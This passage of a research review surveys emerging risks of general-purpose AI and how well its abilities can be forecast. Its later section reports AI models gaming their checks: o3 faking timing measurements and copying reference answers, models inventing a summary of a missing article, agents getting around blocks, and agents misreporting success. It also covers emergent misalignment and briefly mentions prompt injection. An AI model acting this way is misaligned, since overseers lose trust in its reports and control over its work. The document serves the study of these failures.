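# Emerging risks of general-purpose AI short of general intelligence, and how far they can be forecast

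## What are emerging risks, and why can AI short of general intelligence pose them?

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform many kinds of task in many settings. The model behind a chatbot, for example, can draft a letter, correct computer code, translate a contract and answer a question about chemistry, while a chess program can only play chess. An emerging risk is one that arises at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet. Both definitions follow the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a scientific review that governments launched at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and over 30 countries and international organisations named members to its advisory panel.

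The 2026 edition is narrower than the first, published in January 2025, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's environmental impact. Bengio and colleagues limited the new edition to emerging risks because these are highly uncertain and careful review can help most there. They meant it to complement broader assessments, such as the work of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has its own *Preliminary Report*.

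The restriction still leaves a wide range of risks, and some are better evidenced than others. Scammers already clone the voices of executives and relatives to trick people into sending money, and the evidence for this harm is solid. The idea that AI systems might one day operate outside anyone's control rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Evidence can emerge quickly, though. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the second edition, Bengio spoke of concerns that were "only theoretical until this year". The early signs mentioned in the interview are deception, cheating and situational awareness, which here means a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it.

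Other writers use different names for much the same technology. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, use the term "foundation models", note that European Union law calls them general-purpose AI models, and reserve "frontier models" for the most capable. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes frontier AI as unpredictable, with abilities and depth of use that may create major risks that are hard to anticipate fully. What counts as general-purpose has also changed. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) left out the image generator DALL·E 3 and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as too narrow. Bengio and colleagues count both DALL·E 3 and the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. They include AlphaFold 3 because people can adapt a model of protein structure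 to other work, such as predicting how proteins interact.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Bommasani and colleagues point out that experts disagree about how to define and measure it, and about whether and when anyone can build it. A study of emerging risks can leave those questions open, because the risks follow from particular abilities, which models acquire one by one and unevenly.

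### How a model gets its abilities

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a very large set of connected calculating units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine the output for a given input. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts the weights, and the model's abilities form during training rather than being written in as rules.

In the first stage, pre-training, the developer collects and cleans an enormous amount of text, often with images and sound. The network then repeatedly predicts a missing piece of this data, typically the next word. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the error would have been smaller. This process runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and covers billions or trillions of examples. A network that has learned some physics or programming can more easily predict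 the next word of a physics textbook or a computer program, which is roughly why such a simple task produces such varied abilities.

Post-training then shapes this base model for use. Developers train it on curated examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and an algorithm makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The reward can reflect human preferences between answers, or it can come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks has helped produce *reasoning systems*, which write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

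Those steps use computing power when the model is run, and using more of it tends to produce better answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and invented a justification. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and chose the coffee bean. They report that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and longer initial training.

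The last step adds tools. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Software around the model, known as scaffolding, prompts it for a plan, carries out the action it outputs, feeds back the result and prompts it for the next action. In 2023, according to the UK government, agents often got stuck in loops or failed at a crucial step. By the end of 2025, they could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

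This sequence has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to know what a model can do: its abilities are not settled when training ends. The UK government noted in 2023 that researchers and users often found abilities that testing before release had missed. It listed cheap ways to add more, among them better prompts, better tools, better scaffolding, a little extra training on good data, and several AI systems working together. None of these needs the computing budget of pre-training, so many people outside the original developer can apply them. A test result therefore describes a model together with the prompts, tools and computing power that the testers gave it. (Whether abilities also arrive in sudden jumps as models grow is a separate dispute.)

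### Uneven abilities

Researchers call the abilities this process produces "jagged" because a model may excel at a hard task and fail at one that looks easier. In 2025, leading systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, while models still often miscounted the objects in a picture. Some of the unevenness probably comes from training. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks works best where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics and code, and pre-training data contain far more about some subjects than others. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

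More recent results show the same pattern at higher levels of ability. Computer security is an example of a strength. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, some developers report that their tests no longer rule out a "high" level of risk, meaning that a model might automate a cyber operation from end to end, or find and exploit weaknesses of real use to an attacker. This is weaker evidence than a demonstration, but the developers are assessing their own products and have little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger.

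One weakness of leading models in mid-2026 was looking carefully at pictures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) contains 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which ranks high in reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is too wide to explain by unusually observant participants. Newer models have since come out, and the result doesn't show whether they share the weakness.

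Models also have different strengths. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026) tested seven coding agents on expert-written engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases. The scores of the top two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, differed by at least 40 percentage points on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. Across all tasks, their scores were only moderately correlated (0.42, where 1 is a perfect correlation). One leading model's abilities are therefore an imperfect guide to those of another that performs similarly overall.

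Averages can also conceal failures inside a single model. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) credits the idea of "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and describes an experiment on an artificial task with two layers. The lower layer computes several sums, and the upper layer builds on them. Researchers trained networks on the upper layer, then examined what they had learned of the lower one. On ordinary inputs the networks' predictions were almost perfect, with an average error less than a thirtieth of the researchers' pass mark. On inputs designed to probe the networks, the predicted probabilities could be off by about 25 percentage points. The networks had learned the sums only patchily, which partly explained their failures. Nobody knows the intermediate steps in a large commercial model well enough to run the same check, so the experiment suggests a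 mechanism but doesn't prove that it operates in such models.

### Why one ability can be enough

An AI often doesn't need to do everything a person can to cause harm, so its weaknesses offer limited reassurance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a figure from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. But a program that finds exploitable flaws in a bank's software is useful to a thief even if it cannot load a dishwasher or count loops in a drawing. In misuse, a person supplies the motive, patience and physical work, and the model has to supply only what that person lacks.

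The abilities that worry specialists are also specific. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, lists deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, cyber-offence, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation (a system's ability to spread copies of itself). By its definition, mass harm could come from malicious people, from systems whose aims conflict with their makers' aims, or from systems that fail.

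One strong ability can be enough to pose a risk when a person supplies the rest, but the AI needs more abilities at once in scenarios that rely less on human help. A biological weapon requires more than knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to judge how far the need for materials still holds people back. Loss of control would require a combination of advanced abilities to evade oversight, carry out long plans and stop others from responding. Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that current systems lacked that combination.

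When a system's abilities are uneven, its weaknesses pose an added risk, because people who see it do well on hard questions may trust it on easy ones. Fewer people would rely on a system that was more uniformly incompetent. Leading models pass medical exams, yet in one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

### From ability to harm

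In this report, a *capability* is what a model can do when someone uses it well, a *propensity* is what it tends to do in ordinary use, and *risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For example, a model may be capable of writing a convincing fraudulent email but usually refuse to do so. The risk then depends on how easily fraudsters can get around the refusal, how many of them try, and how well prepared banks and victims are.

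A model's propensities can change while its measured capability stays the same. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests remained similar. Developers cannot simply specify the tendencies they want, because the mathematical target of training reflects only part of what they intend. For example, training a model to predict the next word only partly trains it to be accurate and helpful.

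Bengio and colleagues sort emerging risks into three classes according to how the harm comes about:

- **Malicious use:** people deliberately employ AI to cause harm, for instance in fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or the development of biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** the system itself fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, from invented facts and faulty code to the hypothetical loss of control.
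- **Systemic risks:** harm arises from widespread use across society, as when automation disrupts the labour market or reliance on AI weakens people's capacity to think and choose for themselves. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase in a different sense, for large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

The classes overlap. When a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an AI agent follows them and leaks its user's data, the misuse works by causing a malfunction. The World Internet Conference instead sorts risks by their impact, into five areas. It judges that crime, damage to the reliability of information and failures in critical systems have already caused considerable harm, whereas the conditions that might set off a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

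AI systems gain abilities faster than researchers can establish what harm those abilities do, so governments often have to decide before that evidence is available. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

Good forecasts would ease this problem, but forecasters might want to predict three different things. The first is what a model will be able to do, such as whether next year's agents could break into a hospital's network without expert help. The second is how a model will behave, such as whether an agent with that ability would stay within its operator's limits when given a harmless task. The third is what harm will follow, such as how many hospitals would lose their records. That depends on who has access to the agents, what the attackers want, and whether hospital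 staff have used the same tools to find the security holes first.

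## Do new abilities appear suddenly?

The next model's abilities would be fairly easy to forecast if they grew steadily with model size. A model's *loss*, its average error at predicting the next word, does fall along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power for pre-training, so engineers can estimate a large model's loss before they train it. But the people who use a model want to know whether it can do particular tasks, such as long addition or finding a flaw in a program. By 2022, researchers had noticed that some of these abilities were absent from every small model they tried and present in the large ones, a pattern called *emergence*. If a dangerous ability can arrive this way, tests on a small model may give no warning about a bigger one.

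### The evidence of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects dozens of examples from earlier work. In a typical example, scores are no better than random guessing across a wide range of model sizes, then rise well above that level in larger models.

Model size here means the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, when their scores jumped. The scores of Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10<sup>23</sup>. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10<sup>22</sup> operations or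 fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> did much better. Techniques could be emergent too, as when asking a model to write out a chain of thought helped only from about 10<sup>23</sup> operations upwards.

One of the examples also led experts to a wrong forecast. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the problem, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and roughly eight times the computing power.

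Wei and colleagues thought that better data or training could lower the thresholds. For example, fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. But another team soon got the same benefit in smaller models with a different design.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also raised what became the main objection in the later debate, that a test that accepts only a perfect answer can hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, loss was already improving in small models whose scores had not moved. The paper considered this an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer that could be partly right.

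### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the objection into a theory. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, the probability *p* that any one token is right rises smoothly too. Now suppose that a test demands *L* correct tokens and gives nothing for a near miss. If mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of passing is *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. The same arithmetic applies to an answer with ten steps:

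| Chance that each step is right | Steps right on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 of 10 | about 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 of 10 | about 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 of 10 | about 60% |

With partial credit, scores rise steadily across these three models, but under all-or-nothing marking the weakest looks incapable and the strongest seems to have acquired a new skill. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each step right half the time produces about one perfect answer in a thousand, so on a test of 100 questions it will most likely score zero and appear to lack an ability that it has but rarely shows.

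Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that the independence assumption is false for real models. If a model's mistakes cluster in the same answers, it gets more answers entirely right than the formula predicts. The formula still reproduced the general shape of the published jumps.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing marking, accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. Counting how many tokens needed correcting showed steady improvement in the same outputs. With many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under all-or-nothing marking.

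Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed examples. Two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text. The other gives full marks if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and nothing otherwise. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

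### What partial credit does not remove

This explains many of the early graphs well, but some people will still see a jump. A model that completes eight steps out of ten is of little use to someone who needs the whole answer. As reliability per step rises from 0.8 to 0.95, that person sees a system that usually fails become one that usually works. The same is true for an attacker whose method depends on every step succeeding. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters for policy may itself be all or nothing. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but grows smoothly under a finer one.

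Partial credit makes the jump easier to foresee. A developer who can measure *p* in small models and knows how it grows can estimate when whole answers will start to be correct. This requires a task with known steps and a way to mark each one, which is simple for addition but much harder for something like running a fraud over several weeks.

Other researchers dispute that scoring fully explains sudden improvements. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. They replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, both of which can register small improvements. All the measures stayed flat until loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. Snell and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a probability-based score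 on MMLU and a common-sense test.

There are also tasks that a small network cannot do at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve only if it has enough layers. Changing how answers are scored would not let a shallower network solve it, so emergence is not always a result of how ability is measured. However, the problem is artificial, and the paper doesn't show how many useful abilities require a minimum number of layers.

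### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Multiple-choice questions ought to be an easy case, since the model only has to pick one option. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo returned to them with six other researchers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2025, tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed the calculation from the model's raw output to its mark and checked, for each question, how closely the result rose with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the calculation went as follows:

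1. The model gives the correct answer a probability among all the things it could write next, and the researchers take the logarithm of that probability. For about 90% of questions, this number tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75).
2. They convert the logarithm back into a probability. This leaves the ranking of the models unchanged, so the rank correlation with compute stays the same.
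3. They discard everything except the listed options and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Now only about 40% of questions tracked compute closely.
4. They give a mark if the correct option has the highest probability. The link with compute weakened further.

Most of the loss of predictability comes from the rescaling, because it makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model is marked correct. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it is marked wrong. The probability of the correct answer is the same in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of it would not predict the mark.

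Larger models typically put more probability on both the correct option and the wrong ones, plausibly because they have learned what kind of answer fits the question. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.02 to 0.04, but raises that of the most likely wrong option from 0.01 to 0.05. It is now more likely to produce the right answer, but it is marked wrong because a wrong option has the highest probability.

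Such accidents don't cancel out over hundreds of questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the mark only when one of them is likely enough to compete with the correct answer, so gains and losses need not balance. A forecaster would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options for each question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that these could vary by many orders of magnitude for any given probability of the correct answer. They saw enough regularity to think that such forecasts might be possible, but they did not produce one.

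The result also weakens the case for the remedy that the 2023 paper proposed. The Brier score had smoothed away LaMDA's jumps, but it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Here it did not restore the lost link with compute, so performance can still be hard to predict even when the curve is smooth.

### Luck in the training run

The comparisons so far are between models of different sizes, usually with one training run per size. Training also involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the data arrive in a random order. A number called the *seed* fixes both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of repeating the same training with many seeds.

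In one study, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks of each size, each from a different random seed. At many sizes, the networks either learned to add the longer numbers or largely failed, with few in between. As the networks grew, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one network per size could therefore see either a sudden breakthrough or a fairly smooth improvement, depending on the seeds.

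This result does not fully support either side of the earlier dispute. The groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. But the size at which a network succeeds varies between runs. Highly successful adders first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a shortcut. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reset the last layers to random values 80 times, and trained each copy further on news text mixed with 10% questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One scored near zero because it failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. All the copies of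 the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about that level or better. Much of the variation was in the modest skill of answering in the required format. Resetting a few layers also only imitates a fresh training run.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small Pythia models that other researchers had trained from scratch. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size, each trained with a different random seed. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy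 of the model and the next.

The researchers also found a change in the transformer's *attention heads*, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. At the moment of the jump, several heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the relevant tokens. The researchers then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. This is direct evidence of a real change in the network, at least for simple pattern tasks in models far smaller than commercial ones.

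The work on random seeds means that forecasters need to estimate how likely an ability is to appear in a given training run, rather than when it will appear. Developers of the largest models can rarely measure that chance, because they can't afford to train the same model many times.

### Bringing an ability out early

Small models may contain useful information about an ability even when they fail every question. Snell and colleagues tried to extract it by fine-tuning, or training a model a little further on examples of the task. They found that fine-tuned models began to succeed at an earlier stage of pre-training than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and that more fine-tuning data made this happen earlier still.

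Their method uses this shift to make a forecast. They model accuracy as *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0), where *L* is the model's pre-training loss, *E* is the loss at which accuracy leaves its floor *B*, and *A* is how quickly accuracy rises as loss falls below *E*. They fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data *D* and fit a curve for how *E* changes with *D*, *E* = *k* × (log *D*)<sup>*α*</sup> + *C*. They then extrapolate the curve to the tiny amount of data in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

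Snell and colleagues fitted these curves to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they could predict the point at which the ability appears using about a quarter of the training compute needed to reach it. On two other tests, they needed about half. A factor of four is useful but small when each generation of models may use several times the compute of the last. They contrast it with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI had reported for abilities already visible in small models. They also warn that fine-tuning may reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills, and they don't know whether it uncovers a hidden ability or speeds up the learning of a new one.

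A newer method gives the model hints instead of extra training. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution, either the beginning or a version with some words blanked out. Hints can make success frequent enough to measure. In the *p*<sup>10</sup> example, a model that gets half its steps right has about a 0.1% chance of completing all ten, but if it sees the first seven, its chance of completing the last three is 12.5%. The researchers fit one curve to accuracy across all model sizes and hint levels, then used it to predict the accuracy of a larger model with no hint.

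Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In the most striking case, models trained with at most 10<sup>20</sup> operations predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10<sup>23</sup> to within 3 points, while an ordinary curve was 13 points too low. That forecast used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had been given the solution influenced each word of the answer. All the hints in these experiments came from a known solution or a stronger model, so the method suits forecasting when models will pass an existing exam. It is less useful for abilities that no one has thought to test, or for tasks that neither people nor existing models can yet solve.

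These forecasts are also based only on a model's size or the length of its pre-training, so they could miss an ability that comes from a new post-training method, more computation when the model is used, or better tools.

### Warning signs during training

A developer could watch a single model as it trains instead of comparing small models with large ones. The obvious way is to test copies saved during training, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, points out that such tests offer limited assurance if a little more training can add an ability. The review also notes that internal mechanisms may develop gradually before an ability suddenly appears. If so, someone who knew which mechanism to watch might get a warning.

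The best-studied case is *induction*, the ability to continue a pattern that has occurred earlier in the text. After reading "Ada Lovelace" once, a model with this ability predicts "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. An attention head in a lower layer first records, at the position of "Lovelace", that the preceding token was "Ada". A head in a higher layer, called an induction head, then finds that position and copies the name. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) gives an equation that uses settings such as the amount of data in each training step to predict when induction heads form. The equation gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings.

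In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tries to predict when an ability will appear in each individual training run. Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language. Thirty had two layers and differed only in their random seeds. The other 15 could not learn induction, because ten saw text without any repetition and five had only one layer. Howe used these 15 to check for false alarms, which most earlier work on warning signals had not done.

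The alarm went off when a head in the first layer began to attend strongly enough to the preceding token. In the 30 normal runs, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came first every time, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training. Runs with earlier alarms also acquired the ability earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a change already under way. None of the 15 blocked runs set off the alarm.

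Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new conditions. It predicted a 300-step window that contained the true moment in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. Further experiments showed that the fixed delay was partly a coincidence. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability. Across 80 runs, the alarm instead came about 84% of the way to the ability. A new rule based on this proportion succeeded in all 5 runs at a learning rate Howe had not tried.

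Howe designed the most informative test to make the alarm fail. In a "trap" language, looking at the preceding token helped predict the next one even without repetition. Howe again blocked the networks from learning induction, and the alarm went off in all ten runs even though the ability never appeared, because the component had formed for another purpose. A stricter alarm, which also required the first signs of copying in the model's output, gave no false alarms in those runs. In ten runs with the trap language but without the block, it went off a median of 1,900 steps before the ability appeared.

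The same mistake is possible with large models, where any given component has many uses. Someone who sees a precursor form in a commercial model can't assume it is there for the ability they are worried about. And the stricter alarm worked because Howe understood how induction operates and could say what other signs should appear.

Howe's paper is a single-author preprint that covers one ability in very small networks. Howe ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card and registered the predictions in a public code repository rather than with a third party. Howe also checked public models from three families, with up to about a billion parameters, and found that the precursor came first there too. But each configuration had only one run, so Howe could not use these models to test forecasts for individual runs.

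Howe says the work does not establish "frontier applicability". Developers of the largest models don't have a set of deliberately blocked training runs for measuring false alarms, and a change in the training recipe can change the timing. Most abilities that worry people also have no known precursor, so a developer who wanted early warning of a model's ability to break into computers would not yet know which part of the network to watch.

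## How do more capable systems fail in ways their developers did not expect?

Someone could accurately forecast a model's abilities and still not know how it will behave in use. Developers choose what to reward during training and what to test before release, but the model may still do something that neither covered. Many of the surprises so far have come from four sources: models finding flaws in how their work is scored, training in one area changing behaviour in others, new kinds of input and output, and long tasks that take agents into situations no one had tested.

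### Finding loopholes in the score

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure's designers intended. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model earns the same reward for a program that works as for one that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers.

The more attempts a model makes, the more likely it is to find such a loophole. If one attempt in 1,000 hits a flaw in the scoring, the chance of at least one hit in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 1% for 10 attempts and 95% for 3,000. A scoring rule can therefore look sound in a short trial and fail in a long training run. Once the model has found the flaw, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to use the same trick again. A more capable model also finds the flaw in fewer attempts, because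 it can read the scoring program and work out what it checks.

A small test can miss behaviours and abilities that a model rarely shows. If users then make a million attempts, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts will appear about 1,000 times.

One of the best-known cases involves o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Early versions were tested by METR, a nonprofit that studies whether leading AI systems could cause catastrophes. According to OpenAI's safety report for the release, the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), METR detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of all attempts, but the rate varied greatly between tasks. In one task, the model had to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip, and it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* describes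 two of the tricks. In one, o3 replaced the functions that measured time, so that its program appeared to finish almost instantly. In the other, it found the reference answer that the test had already computed and submitted it as its own.

METR later varied the instructions to see whether the model would stop if told to. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

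| Instruction added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because medical researchers will build on the result | 70% |

The starting rate of 80%, compared with 1% across all of METR's earlier attempts, shows that the rate of cheating depends heavily on the task. Differences of 10 or 15 points could be chance unless METR made many runs, but no instruction came close to ending the behaviour. Wording may have a larger effect than METR found. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project for a course on AI safety, found that the model cheated in all ten runs under the original prompt and in three of ten under a different instruction.

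Reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to be part of the cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. (Specification gaming is another name for reward hacking.) In one setting, the model must complete a set of tasks, including summarizing an article, but the article file is empty and the scoring program checks only that each answer has the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scoring program and invented a summary of the missing article. In another, a customer-service model must send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and the test is whether it leaves out the link more often when the customer is angry.

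Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all the leading models they tried cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. They then compared four pairs of openly available models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model cheated more in every pair, with a relative increase of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because so much of the training uses coding problems. Some of the increase reflects ability rather than inclination, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a complicated task to cheat at it.

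Giving a trained model more time to reason had a weaker effect. Every model cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, but in three of six cases the margins of error overlapped. Telling models not to exploit a particular feature of the task, or letting them give up, substantially reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

Most of those models date from 2025, but newer ones also cheat. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early set of programming tasks when METR tested it in early 2026. In June, the software company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. The same month, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than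 in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The rate was so high that METR could not give a robust estimate of the length of task the model can complete. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, also found explicit reward hacking in two finished products, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code.

Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Results on the ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same pattern, except for Claude models, while results on another benchmark, SpecBench, showed the opposite. The methods of cheating have clearly become more elaborate, but the frequency depends on how a developer trained the model and how hard the task is. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes resumed cheating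 on harder versions. A low cheating rate on current tests is therefore weak evidence of how often models will cheat on the longer tasks they are given next year.

Closing one loophole may also lead a model to look for another. When the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. The research organisation Transluce found similar behaviour outside tests. It searched transcripts of people working with coding agents for cases where the agent lied about its success or weakened the checks on its work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

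### Training on one thing changes others

Reward hacking at least has a visible connection to the reward. Some training changes behaviour that seems to have no connection to the training examples at all. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had already trained to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with some Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. ("Emergent" here means that nobody trained the model to be malicious in general, and the term doesn't imply a jump with model size.)

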